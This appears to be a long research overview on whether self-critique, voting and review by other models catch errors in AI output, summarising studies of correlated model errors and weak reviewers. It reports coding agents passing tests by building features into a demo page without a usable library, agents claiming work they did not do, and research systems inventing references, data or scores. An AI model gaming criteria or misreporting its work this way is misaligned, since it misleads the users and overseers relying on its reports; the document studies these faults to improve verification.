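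Agreement measures how stable a model's answer is. A stable answer is more likely to be correct only where the model's errors are scattered. Finding out whether they are scattered on a given type of task requires comparing the model's repeated answers with known correct ones. Stability is useful without this comparison for other purposes, such as deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on his stored samples, Ding stopped once a consensus had formed, which cut the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20 without changing how often the majority answer was wrong.

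## Does a second instance or another model find what the first missed?

A model that answers the same question 50 times has the same training, prompt and information each time, but a reviewer can differ from the generator in any of these. In fresh-context review, the same model checks the output in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. The reviewer may also have a different role, such as checking only whether the work meets the requirements, or different information, such as a log of the commands the generator ran. In cross-model review, a different model checks the output, usually one from another developer. Pipelines often change several of these at once, so if the results improve, it may not be clear why.

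Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared ten ways of reviewing the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. (One of the modules counted business days, like the payroll function.) The same model then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all. Song ran 90 review sessions for each of the ten conditions, and a program compared the findings with the list of planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two:

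F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second pass in that session | The whole conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Same model, new session | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same model, new session as a "sub-agent" | The request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
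| GPT-5.4 | The work | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | The request and the work | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The request and the work | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The request and the work | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |

Song averaged the F1 scores from each session, so the values differ slightly from F1 computed from the average precision and recall. Even the reviewer with the highest recall missed about 60% of the planted errors in an average session.

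### The same model in a new session

A model that reviews its work in the same session can still see its earlier reasoning and may repeat it. Tsui's experiments give another reason to start a new session. Models corrected more planted errors when the errors were in the user's message than when they were in the model's own reply, although moving natural errors to the user's message rarely helped.

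In Song's experiment, fresh-context review had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for review in the same session. The difference is not statistically significant, and it may not be due to the new session, because the same-session reviewer saw the original request and the fresh-context reviewer didn't. When the new session included the request, F1 was 23.8%, although that reviewer also had a different role.

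A new session did not noticeably change which errors the model found, either. Of the planted errors that at least one of two reviews found, one in the same session and one in a fresh context, both reviews found 59.9% on average. For two fresh-context reviews, the overlap was 52.2%.

Only a second pass in the same session differed significantly from fresh-context review, and it did worse. On this evidence, users who want another review should start a new session, but they should probably trust its approval about as much as approval from the original session.

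### Changing the role or the information

Giving a model a new role changes what it checks for but gives it no new information. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash compared successful and failed attempts at the same command-line tasks using three criteria: whether the attempt met every requirement, had correctly formatted output, and had logs free of errors. With any single criterion, the model preferred the successful attempt 75.2% to 76.4% of the time. Combining all three raised this to 78.3%.

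Assigning roles can also make reviewers less independent if one reviewer sees another's verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Song's report on that pilot has not been peer reviewed.

The effect of withholding the request is unclear. In the main experiment, withholding it raised F1 by 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. Song suggests that a reviewer without the requirements has to examine the work itself instead of going through a checklist. However, a reviewer who saw only the payroll code would have to guess which days the company wanted to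 count.

Giving a reviewer more information can be more useful than giving it a new role. In one of Kwok and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster but returned the same results. Two attempts produced faster queries. In the successful one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the results. In the failed one, it created a new database instead and never compared the results on the real one. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified this difference from the logs, which it could not have done from the two queries alone. A review that uses such logs is partly an outside check, because the results come from the database rather than the generator.

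### A different model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 openly available models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged whether proposed solutions were correct. Lu and colleagues define the *verifier gain* as

gain = precision − solver accuracy

Precision here is r in the earlier formula, so the checker that raised confidence from 70% to 79% has a gain of 9 percentage points. The gain is also the expected improvement from generating solutions until the checker accepts one. In tests with up to ten attempts per problem, the gain predicted the actual improvement well.

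Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked those of other models in the same family, and largest when they checked those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. A checker was more likely to accept a wrong solution if its own solutions tended to resemble the solver's.

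Part of this pattern may arise because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A model that solves 90% of problems can gain at most 10 points by checking its own answers, but it could add up to 40 points to a weaker model that solves 60%. A strong model would therefore show larger gains when checking models from other families, even if it judged its own answers and theirs equally well. This ceiling doesn't apply to the false acceptance rates, but a strong model's own errors are probably on harder problems, where wrong answers are also harder to recognise.

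Lu and colleagues propose that strong reasoning models gain so little from checking themselves partly because they already check as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. The research on "fake verification" found, however, that such phrases don't always reflect an effective check.

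Gains also depended on the task and were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for factual questions. A completed Sudoku is easy to check, but confirming a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it.

In Song's experiment, which included newer models, GPT-5.4 had a higher F1 than a fresh-context review by Claude Opus 4.6, but the difference was not significant. The two reviews differed more clearly in which errors they found. In the first run, Claude matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference.

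The improvement may not have come from pairing different models. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, so it may be a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where neither session failed, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash also came from a different developer than Claude, yet its F1 was no higher than that of Claude's same-session review. Song acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

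The best reviewer may depend on the type of work. On code, fresh-context review by Claude had the highest F1 (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request), but on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored much higher (42.1% against 24.5%). Song did not test these differences. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms raised by reviewers from other developers to gaps in the reviewers' own knowledge. Most of these were claims that one of the generator's features or tools did not exist.

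The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its records are uneven. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output, and Song calls them unverified. Song excluded one run because 92% of its descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings in the comparison of 56.7% with 42.7%. The first run also had the highest totals. Over all three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

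Song used planted errors, which may be easier to catch than natural ones, and counted any genuine flaw outside the planted set as a false alarm.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced a similar question long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

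*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. According to an account on Jack Ganssle's blog, each version went through a million tests, and the results were incompatible with independence at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that two or more failed on the same input far more often than expected.

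Two versions can fail together even if their programmers did not copy from one another, because the same inputs may be difficult for both. Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, but two versions will both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures in the 1986 experiment to common readings of an ambiguous specification, similar designs and similar reasoning. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to the conditions in which people write the programs would do little to prevent such failures.

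Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing it. The experiment's conclusion applied only to the problem the programmers had worked on. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton showing that several versions can still make a system more reliable even when their failures are not independent.

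### How often language models share errors

Different language models often learn from similar text, so one would expect them to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

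Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Having different developers also doesn't guarantee that two models differ much. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

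Accurate models agree on most questions just because they are usually right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two models with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more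 similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Tan and colleagues found that a Llama model shared only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors, but this figure measures something different from Kim and colleagues' 60%. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues considered every question on which the Qwen model repeated a mistake, including those that the Llama model got right, and counted an error as shared only if the Llama model made the same mistake in every sample.

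Both figures could be true of the same two models. Suppose one model gives the same wrong answer every time to each of 100 questions. The other model is wrong on 30 of them and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 18 of those 30, or 60%. If it repeats that answer in every sample on only 9 questions, it shares just 9% of the first model's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues' models also wrote their own answers, which leaves more room for different mistakes than choosing from four options.

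The lower figure is more encouraging for a pipeline in which a second model answers the question separately, because it includes the questions the second model would get right. A reviewer that sees the first model's answer could still accept a mistake it would not have made itself.

### The effective number of reviewers

When reviewers share errors, adding more of them helps less. For each item, let a reviewer's error be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these errors have the same variance σ² for all n reviewers and the same correlation ρ between any two. The variance of their average is then

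σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent reviewers it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, nine reviewers count as nine. If ρ is 0.44, they count as 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more reviewers would not help much, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, about 2.3 here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, every model judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the effective number was 2.18. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.440 and the effective number 1.99.

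Kohli's ρ is the correlation between models being wrong on the same items, whether or not their wrong answers match. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, but they all chose the same wrong label on only 29 of these. So the effective number of judges reflects how often models are wrong together, not how often they give the same answer. It also doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, though the two are fairly consistent here. The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, the best single model 71.8%, and the majority vote 72.0%. Two independent judges of average accuracy would do no better than one, and three would reach at least 75%.

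Verdicts were more reliable when all nine models agreed, but 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were still wrong. Kohli calculates that the figure would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness barely changed the effective number of independent judges. Asking the models to reason first lowered it to 1.94.

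Using only the best model from each of the seven families did not help either, and gave an effective number of 1.93. The strongest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. So although Lu and colleagues found that checks work better across families, models from different developers may still miss the same errors.

Some of the correlation may come from the sentence pairs, since many were ambiguous by design and the majority label is sometimes only the more popular reading. But the effective number was still just 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was even lower on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on majority labels of this sort. Kohli estimates that panels of people would have an effective number of about four to six.

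A pipeline that requires two reviewers to approve each output faces the same difficulty. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of wrong outputs. If they decide independently, both will accept 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If their verdicts on wrong outputs have a correlation of 0.44, both will accept

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.44 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.18

or 18%. The second reviewer still removes two-fifths of the wrong outputs that the first one passed, but an independent reviewer would have removed 70% of them. This calculation needs the correlation on wrong outputs alone, which may differ from the correlation over all outputs that Kohli measured.

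Newer models still make correlated errors, even when they produce their verdicts in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The judges applied criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Where a decision model called Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. More expensive versions of the language models also repeated these errors.

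Some of this agreement may arise because the automated judges applied different standards from the human raters, not because they made mistakes. On most of the graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks than the human raters did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Whatever the cause, combining judges helped little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated pipelines in which Jev decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. Even with the best possible settings, these pipelines were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

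### Favouring one's own work

A reviewer might also give its own work higher marks than it deserves, an effect called self-preference. Goel and colleagues cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) as evidence of it. They also found that judges show a similar preference for models that resemble them, so using another model as the judge may not remove the bias.

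Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers to questions from a set of 8,707 without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). After allowing for the reviewed models' accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models whose answers were more like their own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the similarity caused the higher marks.

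A judge can overrate similar models even if it doesn't favour them. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others by marking their answers against its own. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

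Rewriting the work in another style might make a reviewer's verdict fairer if the reviewer is biased toward a familiar style. But if the reviewer relies on the same false assumption as the generator, it will probably accept the error however the work is worded.

### Model reviewers at their best

Model reviewers can still be useful, particularly for choosing between several attempts. An ordinary model judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, which led to ties in 27% of comparisons on Kwok and colleagues' command-line tasks. Their procedure instead averages the possible scores from 1 to 20, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives a probability of 60% to a score of 17 and 40% to a score of 12, the attempt scores 15. The procedure repeats the evaluation eight times for each of the three criteria and averages the results.

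For the two database queries, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale produced a tie in 88 of 100 trials and ranked the successful attempt higher in the other 12. The new method ranked the successful attempt higher in 77 trials and the failed one higher in 23.

Kwok and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between attempts by stronger models. The chosen attempt counted as a success if it met the benchmark's own criteria.

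| Benchmark | Attempts | Average success | Success of chosen attempts | With a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks) | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | One each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The reviewer therefore achieved 38% of the possible improvement on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. On the software repairs, the best of the three generators succeeded 76.8% of the time on its own, so adding the reviewer gained 1.4 points over using that model alone. Still, a fairly cheap model improved on the work of much stronger ones without extra training.

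Repeating the evaluation, like repeating an answer, reduces random variation but not bias. The reviewer preferred the successful attempt 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with 16.

Even with a good reviewer, the chosen attempt failed on 13.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. On 7.9% of tasks, all five attempts had failed, so any choice would have been wrong. On another 5.6%, at least one attempt had succeeded, but the reviewer preferred a failed one. The procedure always submits the attempt with the best score. Using the scores to accept or reject work would require setting a minimum score and measuring how many failed attempts exceed it.

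## Which faults pass every internal check?

When a reviewer prefers a failed attempt to a successful one, it has missed a difference that a better reviewer might have seen. Other faults can pass self-critique, voting and review by another model, either because none of these checks has the evidence that would expose the fault or because they all rely on the assumption that caused it.

Studies of coding agents and automated research systems repeatedly find six such faults, and one output can have several. A model sometimes catches one from background knowledge or by a lucky guess, but passing the internal checks is weak evidence that an output has none of them.

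### The checker cannot see the evidence

RAGTruth is a collection of AI-written answers in which people have marked the errors. In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, reports that a model was shown this answer three times and found no error each time. When the same model also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

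The answer reads like a careful refusal to guess, and it would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. Let y be the answer, w a set of passages for which it is correct, and w′ a set for which it is wrong. A checker that receives only y must treat the two cases alike:

P(accept | y, w) = P(accept | y, w′)

For such an answer, the false acceptance rate α equals β, the share of correct outputs that pass, so a pass is no evidence that the answer is correct. A more capable checker may better estimate how often passages on building costs include prices, and so may guess right more often, but it still cannot determine whether this particular passage does. This is an example of the data-processing inequality, the general result that processing a signal cannot add information that the signal did not carry.

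Kumar and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims it flags and the share of sound claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the document and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document the three scores differed by only about 0.02.

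Background knowledge can partly replace the missing evidence, especially for well-known facts. Kumar and colleagues had two models answer 500 factual questions with and without supporting text. Without the text, a small Llama model was right 32% of the time and the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 45% of the time. With it, they reached 93% and 95%.

Background knowledge can also mislead a checker. Given a question and an answer but no supporting text, Gemini rejected 54% of the correct answers, compared with 20% when given only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the model to form its own answer and reject others, although the two prompts were also worded differently.

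Looking for contradictions within an answer didn't help either. It reduced false alarms, but the checker then found only 30% of the marked errors, down from 65%. Most of the answers were internally consistent and contradicted only the source.

A model's work can get worse if the model acts on the verdict of a checker that lacks the necessary evidence. Kumar and colleagues took 1,080 responses to instructions with precise requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. Gemini reviewed each response, and the model that wrote it then revised it once.

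| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None (original responses) | 84% |
| Review by a model that saw only the response | 70% |
| A bare request to revise | 87% |
| Review by a model that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A program's exact list of failures | 90% |

With a bare request, the models fixed 98 failures and broke 56 requirements that they had already met. With feedback from the reviewer that had not seen the instructions, they fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements. The reviewer had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as failures, and the other 146 were side effects of other edits.

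A reviewer that doesn't know the request is an extreme case. In a follow-up with 300 of the responses, the reviewer saw the user's request without its precise requirements, as if they were in a separate set of instructions. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. The bare request is not a safe alternative on every task, either. On grade-school maths problems, it reduced accuracy from 88% to 69%, while the reviewer that saw only the worked solution reduced it to 85%.

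Showing the checker the source is the remedy, but the choice of material matters. For news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave the checker a correct human-written summary along with the original article. This removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, apparently because the checker objected to true statements that the human-written summary had left out. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers made in advance and tested met the thresholds they had set, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them.

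### The generator and the checker misread the task in the same way

A checker can have all the evidence and still judge it by the wrong standard. For example, a second session of the payroll agent's model might also take "working days" to mean Monday to Friday.

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, found a misreading of this type when they audited 75 papers by five automated research systems, which develop ideas, run experiments and write up the results with little or no human help. One task was to minimize a cost, but a paper by a system called DeepScientist described the raw cost as a score for which higher is better. The paper therefore presented a baseline cost of 1,035.1 as the best result when it was the worst. A reviewer who accepted the paper's definition of the score would have found nothing wrong with its comparisons. The auditors found the error by running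 the submitted program with the task's own evaluator.

Many requests leave gaps that the reader has to fill. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, describe a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a user listed more than one default network address. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the official repair, but it differed from the official tests on two points that the bug report did not mention. It required an error message if the list was empty, although the official tests did not, so it rejected a correct repair. It also did not check the order of the addresses, although the official tests did, so it accepted a repair that they rejected.

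Other agents had written these repairs. If GPT-5.6 Sol had written one itself, it might have filled both gaps the same way, and its test would then have passed.

Someone who knows what the user wants has to see the interpretation or supply examples of correct results to expose a shared misreading. This can be quick, since a payroll developer who reads "I will count Monday to Friday" before the agent starts is likely to mention the holidays.

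### The tests record what the code does

A model can also misread what a function should do when it writes tests from faulty code, because it may take the code's behaviour as intended. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, give an example from a widely used Java library. A method meant to check whether two pieces of text had the same contents returned "false" when the same text was stored in two different types of object. A model that read the method wrote a test asserting that the two texts were different. The test passed, and fixing the bug would have made it fail.

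To measure how often this happens, Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests for 318 faulty methods from real projects and for the repaired versions, then ran every test on both versions.

| What the model read | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that exposed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Reading the faulty code made a model about eight times as likely to write a test that confirmed the bug, and about a third as likely to write one that exposed it. Most of the other tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the repaired code, so they were correct but missed the bug. The models that wrote the most useful tests from repaired code also tended to write the most misleading ones from faulty code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code better may follow its mistakes more closely.

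They had some success with a remedy in which the model first described what the method was probably meant to do, then wrote tests from that description without seeing the code. Averaged over the models, this raised the number of methods with at least one bug-exposing test from 45 to 73 of the 318. Adding the description while leaving the code in view helped much less. Even the better procedure missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, partly because the model had to infer the description from the faulty code.

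An agent repairing software usually has a bug report as well. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu and colleagues had 12 combinations of model and agent software write tests for 619 reported bugs. They ran these tests on 82,579 agent-written repairs that official tests had already classed as right or wrong. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong repairs but accepted only 50.2% of the right ones. For 9.2% of the bugs, its tests failed on the original code, passed on the official repair and judged every other repair correctly. No other combination did better, though the researchers had excluded the bugs that were easiest to reproduce.

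By the formula for r, a pass on tests with these error rates would still raise confidence in the output of a generator with 70% accuracy to about 91%, though probably by less when an agent tests its own repair. A wrong test can also do harm before the final verdict. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that incorrect expectations can misdirect a repair.

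Model-written tests can do very well where the correct behaviour is known. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compares model-written and human-written tests on 29 past bugs in Python programs. Tests that a model wrote using retrieved context detected 69% of the bugs, while the general-purpose tests people had written detected 17.2%. The experiment concerned regression testing, in which developers add tests when they fix a bug to catch it if it returns. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would have discovered the bugs itself.

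*Rebuild Dossier* (2026) argues that an agent's claim that tests pass needs a separate check, and uses mutation testing to provide one. A program makes small deliberate changes to the code and records whether the tests fail. If they still pass, they are too weak. But a test that asserts a wrong result may still fail when the code changes, so mutation testing will not reveal that the result is wrong. To catch that error, the expected results have to come from somewhere other than the code, such as a specification, a calculation by hand or the company's calendar. Tests written by people have gaps too. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 79 faulty repairs that a popular benchmark had counted as successes.

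### The output meets the criterion without doing the task

Even a correct criterion covers only part of what the user wants, and an agent that works towards it may neglect the rest. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two coding agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it in another programming framework. The result had to be a library of components that other developers could reuse. Such a library does nothing visible until a page uses it, so the researchers' 222 tests ran on a demonstration page. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run the tests and see which behaviours failed, but could not read the tests' code.

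In seven of those 12 runs, the agent programmed at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was either unused or missing. All seven runs passed at least 221 of the 222 tests. Four other runs passed all 222 with a page that used the library, so the score did not indicate whether the library was usable. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

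Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they disabled one agent's resizing code, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the page had its own copy. In a run where the page used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The researchers' tests came from outside the generator, so this fault can also pass an outside check. A model that reviews the output against the same criterion is unlikely to catch the fault unless it inspects how the output meets that criterion. The study involved only two agents and three runs in each condition, and Ma and colleagues do not know how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

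Meng and colleagues found a more destructive case in their audit. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation when reading it. A program by the AI-Researcher system moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score but ruined the table. A majority of model judges flagged this program as a violation, but only two of five flagged a DeepScientist program that used the same trick, so the audit counted that one as clean.

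Someone who tried to use the result would have found either fault quickly. A developer could have imported the library into a new page, and a reader could have looked up a customer's postcode in the rearranged table.

### The output describes things that do not exist

A language model can write a convincing reference from memory, and it is likely to accept that reference if it also checks it from memory. Two of the five systems that Meng and colleagues audited, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher, relied on memory for their references, and both invented many. The auditors looked up every reference in scholarly databases, reran the submitted programs and had a model compare each paper's description of its method with the code.

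| System | References that did not exist | Reported scores that the rerun confirmed | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

The Google researchers who ran the audit also built ScientistOne, which they designed to avoid these faults. People confirmed the flagged references and scores but only a sample of the verdicts on methods. Some failures are also less serious than they look. The three AutoResearchClaw references flagged as non-existent were all to one real paper, cited under a wrong title, and some of the system's scores did not reproduce because files were missing or results varied by chance.

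In several papers, the reported number was real but came from something other than the work described. For one AI Scientist v2 paper, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a different experiment in the same project. The model writing the paper had received summaries of all the experiments and chosen a better score. A search of the logs for 25.39 would have found it. The auditors noticed the problem because they reran the submitted program.

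The part of AutoResearchClaw that wrote its papers had no access to the program's logic. It made up algorithm names and descriptions from other information about the experiment, so the papers often described the wrong method. ScientistOne checks claims against its records before it finishes a paper, but one of its papers still described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when the program never called a language model.

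Systems can also invent data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran two research systems on a classification task after secretly changing 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that had learned the true rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%. The researchers found no sign that the systems had trained on the test data. But in four of its 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97% and 100% after using part of the supplied data or creating a new dataset. Its papers did not always disclose this.

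An automatic reviewer could have found such a paper coherent, with a clear method and excellent results. Luo and colleagues could tell the results were impossible because they had set the ceiling themselves.

Agents sometimes report actions or products in the same way, as the earlier studies of unopened files and unsupported work reports showed. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, one agent reported that it had implemented the library, including sorting, selection and resizing. It had written only a single 1,758-line file for the demonstration page, and no library. Listing the files would have exposed this. Checking that something exists is usually easy, but it doesn't show whether a real reference supports the claim it accompanies.

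### Something necessary is missing

A reviewer can find a wrong statement by reading it, but noticing an omission requires some idea of what should be there. If the reviewer derives that idea from the output, or has the same gaps as the generator, it will not notice what the generator left out.

In the other six runs of the library experiment, the agents had no access to the 222 tests and decided for themselves when they were finished. They all produced real libraries, but between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours were missing or wrong. The agents' own tests did not cover the interactive behaviour that users of a data table would notice. One agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided that "the unit tests cover the logic". It had the complete original table to compare with but didn't use it.

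Research papers can omit the experiments that went badly. Luo and colleagues tested whether the two systems chose which experiments to report by looking at test results, which researchers are supposed to keep separate until the end. They gave each system sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by performance on the training and validation data, which researchers may use to choose between methods. At first the test results followed the same ranking. The researchers then reversed only the test results, so that the lowest-ranked candidate had the best test result. After the reversal, AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from none. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

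Selecting the best test result makes a method look better than it is. Suppose five methods are equally good and chance gives their test scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points above the methods' true accuracy. If the paper mentions only the winner, every sentence in it can be accurate, but a reviewer can't calculate the size of this bias without knowing there were five candidates.

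A list of requirements written beforehand can expose missing features, and a complete log can expose missing experiments. Neither helps with a need that nobody thought of and that left no record.

### Auditing the records as well as the paper

Auditors need the code and logs because several of these faults are invisible in the finished work. Luo and colleagues assembled 800 examples from the two systems' projects, half with a methodological fault and half without, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the faulty ones. The researchers had inserted some of the faults themselves.

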